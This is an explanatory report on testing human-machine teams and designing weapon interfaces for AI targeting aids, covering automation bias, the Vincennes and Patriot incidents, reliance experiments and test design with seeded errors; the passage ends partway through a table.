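# Testing human-machine teams and designing weapon interfaces that support operator judgement

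## From machine output to a decision to fire

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, rank threats and propose plans of attack. Some of this software runs inside weapons, but much of it runs on computers in headquarters, where staff use it to choose what a weapon elsewhere will strike. In both cases, the software produces an AI output, such as a label, score, alert, ranking or proposed plan. The operator is the person who uses that output to decide on, approve or stop a use of force. In tests of human-machine teams, operators work with the machine, mainly to find out whether they can tell a right output from a wrong one.

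The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which surveyed officials from ten of the projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. Officials from six said their teams had found risks in using the system in an operational environment.

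### One output, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone films a road where a long vehicle with a cylinder on its back is parked under some trees. The vehicle may be a missile launcher or a water tanker.

The camera records the vehicle as a few hundred pixels, from one angle and through any haze. The video doesn't show what the driver did an hour earlier or who is standing on the far side of the vehicle, and no later processing can recover that information.

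A computer-vision model, a program that engineers have fitted to many labelled example images, then converts the pixels into a number for each category on its list. If the training examples included no water tankers, the model has to label a water tanker as something else. It calculates the numbers using a very large set of fitted parameters, and an operator cannot tell from those parameters why the model gave a particular result.

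Suppose the result is 0.81 for "launcher" and 0.14 for "truck". These are confidence scores, which may or may not match how often the model is right. The software compares the top score with a threshold, a cut-off that a developer or a military unit chose beforehand, say 0.70. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed launchers, so whoever set it also chose the balance between these two errors. The software usually doesn't pass on the truck score. A vehicle that scores 0.69 gets no mark, so on the screen it looks the same as one that scored 0.02.

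The operator sees the machine's output as a mark on a picture. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform on which US commands combine surveillance feeds and work up targets. Vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around them on the user's screen. The paper also reports that the US command for the Middle East fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. If a display shows only boxes, a detection scored 0.71 looks the same as one scored 0.99. Merging many feeds into one mark can also hide how old each feed is, and two feeds that trace back to a single mistaken report may look like two confirmations.

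The operator then has to read the mark, and can miss or misread information that is on the screen. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, partly blames the display of the ship's Aegis combat system. The display was so complicated that the controllers wrongly believed the aircraft was descending towards them. They then trusted Aegis too much to challenge its identification of the aircraft.

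At the approval stage, Maven users can select a detected target, see which aircraft or other weapons are in reach, and compare the options by constraints such as time to strike, all in the same interface. By then they are deciding how best to hit the object rather than what it is, and they won't see any doubt about the identification unless the designers include it at this step. The pace adds to the difficulty. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose account appears in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models (AI systems that work with text) and 5,000 afterwards. The higher figure is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended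 up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates why an observer might be unable to tell automation bias (the habit of following machine advice even when it is wrong) from justified agreement.

By the last step, weapon release, the image used to approve the strike is some minutes old, and the vehicle may have moved or a bus may have pulled up beside it. Feedback after the strike is also poor. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a hypothetical vision system that confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike. The wrong building happens to hold enemy fighters too, so the mission succeeds and nobody learns that the identification failed.

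An interface designer cannot show the operator the far side of the vehicle or supply the missing category, but can perhaps warn that such gaps exist. The system already holds the score, the runner-up category, the threshold and the age of the image, so the designer can choose whether to display them. Showing more information is not necessarily better, as the *Vincennes* display shows.

### Where the person comes in

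Systems differ in how much of this path they leave to a person. The usual US definitions come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It does not have to be connected to a weapon. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* gives examples such as software that proposes targets, calculates an attack's expected collateral damage or suggests a course of action. Nothing happens until somebody acts on the output, so the interface is mainly there to help the operator check it, rather than to stop the system. The operator needs to see the original image and the source and age of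 the data, and to be able to reject a proposal as easily as accept it.

The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only what an operator has selected, even if it then steers itself. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. As Puscas points out, a weapon whose software finds and classifies a target and then presents it to a person for a decision is not autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The interface for such a weapon has to show exactly which object the weapon will hit and get the operator's approval to hit it. Approval for a group can be harder to interpret. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm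 arrives. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank hiding nearby. An interface for group approval therefore has to show which targets belong to the group and what the weapon will do if the group breaks up.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets without further input unless the person watching overrides it. The standard use is defending a ship or base against a salvo of missiles, when there may be no time to approve each shot. The interface must show what the weapon is about to do early enough for the operator to intervene, and the stop control must work in the seconds that remain. Puscas says control requires observability (the operator can see the system's status), predictability (the operator understands how it will behave) and directability (the operator can change what it does). Supervision makes all three harder to maintain, because people cannot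 stay attentive to a system that almost never requires intervention.

Finally, some weapons select their own targets after activation with nobody supervising. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which formally includes supervised weapons too. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, which reportedly picks and attacks targets without a radio link. With an unsupervised weapon, the operator has to exercise judgement before launch. The interface must let the operator set the kind of target, the area and the duration, and must show what else in that area the weapon might mistake for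 a target.

The same hardware can move between these categories. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", meaning in a supervisory role. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts the person "in the loop". A test therefore has to use the mode that the unit will use, which may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while a Pentagon official maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Actual practice can also depart from the formal category without any change of policy. For example, a targeter who formally approves each target but accepts every proposal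 within seconds is doing something closer to supervision.

### Why the model's accuracy is not the pair's accuracy

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a dataset, a fixed collection of examples with known answers. That figure is an average over the conditions in the dataset. Brookings gives the example of an operator who hears that her system is 90% accurate. The system may be right in 90% of all test cases and still fail every time in poor visibility, so the figure would not help her in fog.

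Even if the average held everywhere, it would describe the model alone. Consider a simple choice between "target" and "not a target". Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *p* the share of its right outputs that the operator follows, and *q* the share of its wrong outputs that the operator overrules. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

The dataset supplies *a* and is silent on the other two. Some invented values show how much they matter:

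| Model's accuracy (*a*) | Right outputs followed (*p*) | Wrong outputs overruled (*q*) | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% | 70% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |

In the first row, the operator accepts every output and adds nothing. In the second, the operator catches some errors but rejects more right outputs than wrong ones, so the pair does worse than the model alone. With a model that is right nine times in ten, an operator who wrongly rejects just 5% of its right outputs must catch 45% of its wrong ones to break even. The last two rows compare an older model with a better one whose users have stopped checking, and the upgrade lowers the result. This could happen in practice. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less likely to notice critical information and take over as the automation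 grows more reliable.

The formula still makes the team look better than it is, because it counts a missed launcher and a strike on a water tanker as equal errors. A useful test reports them separately. A person's *p* and *q* also vary with the display, the time available, the workload and the sort of mistake the model makes, so testers cannot measure them once and reuse them for the next version of the screen. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a US expert committee, states that a team's performance is not an aggregate of individual performances. The committee judges that a human-AI team will outperform either party working alone only if the people in it can predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its input and control it in time.

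### Integration, teaming and two kinds of test

Human-systems integration is the practice of designing and testing technology together with the people, procedures and training it depends on. It applies to every system described so far. Human-machine teaming is a narrower idea, though people often use the term for any pairing of soldier and software. Definitions vary, but one set of criteria that Brookings reports requires the machine to pursue the same goal as the person, be able to act on the situation itself, and coordinate its actions with the person's.

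MAGIC CARPET, a landing aid for US Navy pilots that Brookings describes, is a fair example of a human-machine team. The pilot holds the flight path to the aircraft carrier while the computer makes the hundreds of small corrections the pilot used to make. They share the task of landing the aircraft, both move it, and each depends on what the other does. A model that draws yellow boxes on a video does not meet that standard because it does not change the situation.

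Some researchers would drop the team metaphor. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that it misleads users about what the machine can do, and prefers terms like "supertools" that make clear the person is in charge. The National Academies committee disagrees. It thinks the metaphor leads designers to focus on coordination and mutual back-up, and says that calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal authority. Both positions keep the person in command. Testers would measure whether people read the yellow box correctly, but for a true team they would also measure whether the person and the machine hand tasks over and recover from each other's mistakes.

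The two main forms of testing are developmental and operational. Developmental tests are meant to find faults while the design can still change. Testers might watch a few operators use a simulator, notice that most of them overlook the age of an image, and have the designers change where it appears. Operational tests are meant to show whether the whole system works for its mission when typical users operate it under realistic conditions, with their normal workload and an opponent who tries to deceive them. Leaving users out until the operational test leads to costly rework. To avoid this, the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for early testing of human-systems integration, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches what the system can do).

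Practice has lagged behind such advice. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on the technology and neglected how it fits with its operators. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, want users involved throughout a system's life, including after it enters service. In the auditors' survey that KJZZ reported, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

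### What policy asks of the operator

The Department of Defense directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly argues, from the laws of war, that the people using a system must comply with the law and that the system cannot do it for them. Neither position specifies what an operator must be able to see or do when deciding whether to fire. As Just Security notes, "appropriate" has no agreed definition, and the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the circumstances.

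Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group whose conclusions the National Academies committee sets out, offer more concrete criteria. They hold that a person has meaningful control only with freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An engineer can check some of these by inspection, for instance by confirming that the screen has a working "reject" button. Inspection cannot show whether an operator eight hours into a shift, with a queue of targets waiting, understands the situation well enough to press it when the vehicle under the trees is a water tanker. Policy can put a person at that point in the process, but only tests with users can show whether a given display lets that person exercise judgement.

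## Appropriate reliance: when to follow the machine and when to overrule it

Testers look for appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An operator who rejects the label "launcher" for a water tanker parked under trees has shown appropriate reliance only if they would have accepted the label for a real launcher, because an operator who rejects every label would also spare the tanker. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, quotes a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

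### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a belief or attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can measure by counting how often the operator accepts or rejects the system's outputs. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs under given conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

Operators' trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. An operator may distrust a system and still follow it because the queue of targets leaves no time to check. Another may think highly of the system and hardly ever look at its screen. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, although 20 of their 22 experiments collected subjective ratings as well as behavioural measures. A trust rating of six out of seven in a test report is therefore not evidence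 of appropriate reliance. High reliance is not sufficient evidence either, because if the system is usually right, a user who accepts every output will appear to have good judgement even without assessing any of them.

### Four outcomes

When a machine gives advice and a person follows or rejects it, there are four possible results:

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if it is a habit) |
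| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (automation bias, if it is a habit) | Correct rejection |

The qualification "if it is a habit" is needed because an operator can be wrong without being biased. Suppose an operator in fog, with no second sensor, follows a system that has been right nine times in ten in fog, and this time it is wrong. The case belongs in the lower left cell, but the operator acted reasonably, and no training or display would have helped without more information. Bias is a tendency to follow or reject the machine more than its record and the available evidence justify. To establish it, a tester needs many cases and has to know what the operator could have checked.

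*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance, for example by approving a strike on a tanker that the software has marked as a launcher. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a launcher that scores just under the detection threshold is not marked, and the operator, who has come to assume that an unmarked road is empty, does not look there.

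Omissions are harder to study because there is no output to accept or reject. To count them, a tester has to treat the machine's silence as advice that nothing is there and give people a chance to contradict it. Omissions can also kill, because if a display normally flags civilians near a target, an operator may read a missing flag as clearance.

### When the operator makes the machine worse

The two cells in which the pair ends up right, correct use and correct rejection, add up to the earlier formula for its accuracy. It holds for tasks with two possible answers, where rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With *a* still the machine's accuracy, and with *c* (for accepting right advice) and *r* (for rejecting wrong advice) in place of *p* and *q*, it reads

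team accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and its operator accepts 95% of its correct outputs and rejects 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the operator accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and rejects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Together they are right 885 times, compared with 900 for the machine alone, because the operator fixes 30 errors but introduces 45.

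To break even, the repairs must equal the damage: (1 − *a*)·*r* = *a*·(1 − *c*), which is where the earlier break-even figure of 45% comes from. Rearranged, the condition is

*r* / (1 − *c*) = *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is how much more readily the operator rejects wrong outputs than right ones. The right side is the odds that the machine is right. With a 90% machine the operator must reject wrong outputs nine times as readily as right ones merely to do no harm, and the requirement climbs steeply as machines improve:

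| Machine's accuracy | Wrong outputs an operator must catch, after rejecting 5% of right ones |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Cannot break even |

In the last row, even an operator who caught every error would lower the result. *r* also tends to fall as *a* rises. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

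A good enough machine should work alone only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose that all 1,000 outputs are target alerts. The operator in the example lets 45 real launchers go and prevents 30 strikes on something else. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, the break-even value of *r* drops from 45% to 4.5%, and this operator is well worth having. Experiments cannot determine whether ten is the right number, because that is a moral and military judgement.

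### The *Vincennes*: what did the machine report?

Both *c* and *r* require knowing what the machine advised. The case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988 with some 290 people on board, shows how hard that can be to establish. Puscas sees too much trust in the ship's Aegis system, while Kahn and colleagues see algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the output.

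The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior U.S. officer, pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had promoted Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Aegis collected radar tracks and radio replies, and people decided what they meant.

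The crew's identification of Flight 655 as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew, came from one such decision. Warships interrogate aircraft by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. Once, early in the flight, a console on the *Vincennes* also registered a Mode II code, which is military and which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the console to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and that area stayed fixed as the aircraft flew on. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, and the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered the track into the Aegis system under that name.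 From then on, Aegis displayed their mistaken identification in the same format as machine data.

The system did have the correct altitude. The recorded data show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but one crew member repeatedly reported over the internal circuit that it was descending. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had a console in front of him that showed the climb, but he passed the report on without looking at it. He said later that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The four large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time.

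It is still unclear why anybody reported that the airliner was descending. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested that a man convinced he was facing an attack may have misread the figures to fit that belief. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, instead attributes the report to a mix-up over track numbers. In this account, Aegis had replaced the airliner's track number with the one that another ship, the *Sides*, was using, and had given the old number to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that it was descending, which was true of the jet. If Cox is right, the software was partly at fault because it reused a number while people were still saying it aloud to refer to the airliner.

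The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the report mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the unanswered radio warnings, a gun battle with Iranian boats and very little time. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than one minute to decide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe repeated the error in his first public statement, which said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

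Meanwhile, the captain of the *Sides*, a less advanced ship, had noticed that the aircraft was climbing gradually and emitting no fighter radar, and had concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that he kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information than he did. His deference to the *Vincennes* may be the clearest case of excessive trust in Aegis that day.

So the accident does not fit into one cell of the table. The crew overlooked accurate altitude data, which is a kind of under-reliance, but the adviser failed to consult the machine's evidence rather than considering and rejecting it. The crew also believed the incorrect F-14 label, but it came from a shipmate. Before coding a real incident or a realistic exercise as automation bias or algorithm aversion, an analyst has to establish which output the person saw, who or what produced it, and whether the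 person knew its source. Crowe asked for better display of altitude trends and more "human engineering", and the Navy later funded research into displays for such decisions.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which draws on the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary and later analyses, the Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe both partly failed. An error in an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made it easier for that chain to end in a shootdown.

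The Patriot case seems to belong in the lower left cell, where operators follow wrong advice. Unlike in the *Vincennes* case, the automation did produce the wrong classification. But the habit of defaulting to the automated settings belonged to the organisation. If doctrine tells a crew to let the system run, the crew is obeying orders when it does so, and it would be odd to diagnose a bias in the individuals. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that when standing procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Crew training was also a factor in the Patriot case. The brief summary leaves out how much information the crews had against the classification and how long they had to use it, so we cannot tell from it what a more sceptical operator would have achieved.

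### Friend or enemy: 9,000 adults and 236 cadets

Accidents have no comparison group, but an experiment can include one. In a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task that a junior soldier might do with a machine's help. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change their answer.

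The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. They switched most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing they preferred the AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI (a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience), rose to 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better balance among those who know a lot.

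The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation, because switching includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A high rate could therefore reflect good judgement. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

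Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part in return for a small course bonus. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis uses only the five easier rounds, in which an attentive person could verify the answer from the picture.

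| Result | Trials counted | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

The top two rows describe the same behaviour, but the percentages in the second are twice as high because it includes about half as many trials. The 1,592 civilian trials in the top row must include rounds where the advice was right, because 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of them, make roughly that number. Nobody can follow wrong advice in those rounds, so including them lowers the rate. The regression behind the second row excludes them and adjusts for AI background,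 attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. An operator's commander would want to know how often the operator goes along with the machine when it is wrong, and the relevant figures for that are 8.3% and 18.2%. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

The figure of about 45% probably overstates how often people rejected right advice. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so if 45% of all rounds ended in a rejection of right advice, people rejected it about nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who started with the right answer, received advice that agreed with it, and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues call the figure algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept right advice, but they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust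 of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The near-identical percentages therefore cannot establish that the two groups were equally averse.

Cadets also responded more than the matched civilians to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested advisers is sensible in real life if the claims about testing are true, since tested systems should be better. It did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the statement about testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

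Trust in AI, as measured by a questionnaire, explained little here. Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the regression the score did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

The comparison between West Point cadets and civilians is only weak evidence that training made the difference. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", and added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military at present. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025, after the arrival of ChatGPT and its successors. Most importantly, cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, which is barely better than chance on a two-way choice.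 People who can do a task have less need of advice and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. The regression adjusts for practice scores and the gap remains, but five practice rounds measure skill crudely, and the adjustment cannot account for motivation, selection into a military academy or the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. Proving it would require a before-and-after comparison or random assignment to training.

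### When the decision is to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to firing at people than telling two silhouettes apart. Civilian participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark. They had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

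These reversals are far more frequent than those of the cadets or civilians in the aircraft task. This may be partly because Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and people that uncertain are tempted to accept a second opinion. In the easier aircraft rounds, people had seen features that settled the answer. If so, the experiment is less informative about killing than about what happens when people are asked to judge advice they cannot check.

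A larger experiment with military participants points the other way. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and showed it to Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives the number of participants as 2,015. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially where many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

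This weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software proposes. But the experiment only compares willingness to approve a strike across two sources of recommendations. It does not measure appropriate reliance, which requires telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If participants were equally reluctant to approve good and bad targets, *r* would rise but *c* would fall. Participants also knew they were in a study and had no further targets waiting. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

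Evidence from real operations is no firmer. Press reports on Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza, described operators approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this early reporting was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem lay with the threshold rather than the operator, as with the Patriot's settings.

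People may also ignore the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, after which the researchers questioned the usual assumption that people always consider a decision aid's data. The adviser on the *Vincennes* who did not glance at his console would be a better example of this than of automation bias or algorithm aversion. Designers need a different remedy for this problem, because warnings about over-trust do not help an operator who is not looking at the machine.

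### Do people and machines do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from outside the military. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Adding the AI helped when people alone outperformed it, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI.

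The break-even condition gives a reason to expect this. The more accurate the machine is relative to the person, the more precisely the person has to choose which of its recommendations to reject, and the less their own knowledge helps them choose. Target identification is a decision task, so the average is a rough warning for targeting. The experiments cover many civilian subjects, and their average cannot predict the result for a trained crew with a particular display. Most participants in such research are not experts: 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. There is also no dependable way to improve appropriate reliance. Of the attempts in those studies, seven had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no clear effect.

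A more recent paper, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment in which teams of people and AI agents outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In it, 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On the questions that measured collaboration, the people first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams missed a right AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and let a wrong one displace their own right answer in 1.7%. With practice, their wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%. In 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither the people nor the agents had given at first, which the two-answer formula does not allow for.

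The teams' worst failures came when the people were wrong and one of the two agents gave the same wrong answer. In those cases, the people passed over the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially susceptible. An operator is in much the same position when their first impression is "launcher" and one of two models gives the same label.

The setting favoured teamwork because Gor and colleagues used questions written to be hard for people and models in different ways, so that one side's knowledge would often cover the other's gaps. Nobody arranges the work that way in a targeting cell, and the operator and the model may fail together because the same haze hides the vehicle's shape from both.

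## How tests with real users are designed

To measure appropriate reliance, testers need both right and wrong outputs, because a crew that approves 200 correct target labels has not shown that it would reject a wrong one. They also need their own record of which outputs are right, and operators who work much as they would in service. Testers can then measure *c*, the share of right outputs that operators accept, and *r*, the share of wrong outputs that they reject.

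### Users, workload and seeded errors

Test participants are better drawn from the units that will receive the system, in roughly those units' mix of rank, experience and training, than from the best crew available or people who helped to develop the software. Top crews and developers often know where the software fails and will catch mistakes that an ordinary shift would miss. The choice of participants can change the results a great deal. In the aircraft-identification experiments by Kahn and colleagues, cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians did.

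Tests also need to give operators the other demands they will face in service, such as a queue of further targets, radio traffic and a commander asking for an answer. An operator with one picture and unlimited time may compare every label with the image, but stop doing so when forty more pictures are waiting. Testers can run the same scenarios at two workloads and use the fall in *r* to measure how much less operators check when they are busier.

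Even a realistic exercise may contain few machine mistakes. If the model is right 98% of the time, operators have to see about 1,500 outputs to encounter 30 wrong ones, which takes 25 hours at one output a minute. Testers can avoid the wait with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately placed in a test to see whether operators catch them. They can replay mistakes the model made on recorded video, or script the display to show a false label. Replayed mistakes are more realistic, while scripting lets testers choose the kind of mistake and put it at the same point for every crew.

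For each error, the testers decide in advance what the operator could have noticed and what will count as a catch. For the road with the parked vehicle, the plan might look like this:

| Seeded error | Evidence within the operator's reach | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Water tanker labelled "launcher" | Hose fittings, visible after zooming in | Rejecting the label or requesting another look |
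| Launcher left unmarked | The vehicle itself, in an unmarked part of the video | Marking it by hand |
| Correct label on an image 40 minutes old | The time stamp | Asking for a new image before approval |
| Two feeds that repeat one mistaken report | The same original source listed under both | Treating them as one report |

A few experts should examine each case beforehand without time pressure. If they cannot find the mistake using the information that operators will have, an operator's failure to spot it is not evidence of poor reliance, though the display may be leaving out something essential. The right outputs need to look as doubtful as the wrong ones. If every seeded error came with a blurred image and every right output with a sharp one, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting anything blurred.

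Operators should know that the system can err, as they would in service, but not how often or where it will err in the test. If testers told them to look for mistakes, the exercise would become a search for errors. Afterwards, the testers should reveal which errors they planted, or the operators may return to their unit with a false idea of how often the real system fails.

### With the aid, without it, and with another display

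A catch rate alone cannot show whether the machine helps. Testers also need to measure how similar operators do on similar tasks without it. US Air Force experiments with serving crews made this comparison, which gives testers separate figures for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Testers have good reason to want all three, because a review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

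Comparing displays works the same way. Suppose designers want to know whether showing the age of an image helps. If one crew uses the old display on an easy scenario and another crew uses the new one on a hard scenario, the result could come from the crews, the scenarios or the displays. Nor can one crew simply repeat a scenario with the new display, because its members will remember where the tanker was. A common solution is to prepare several sets of scenarios and rotate them:

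| | First session: set 1 | Second session: set 2 | Third session: set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
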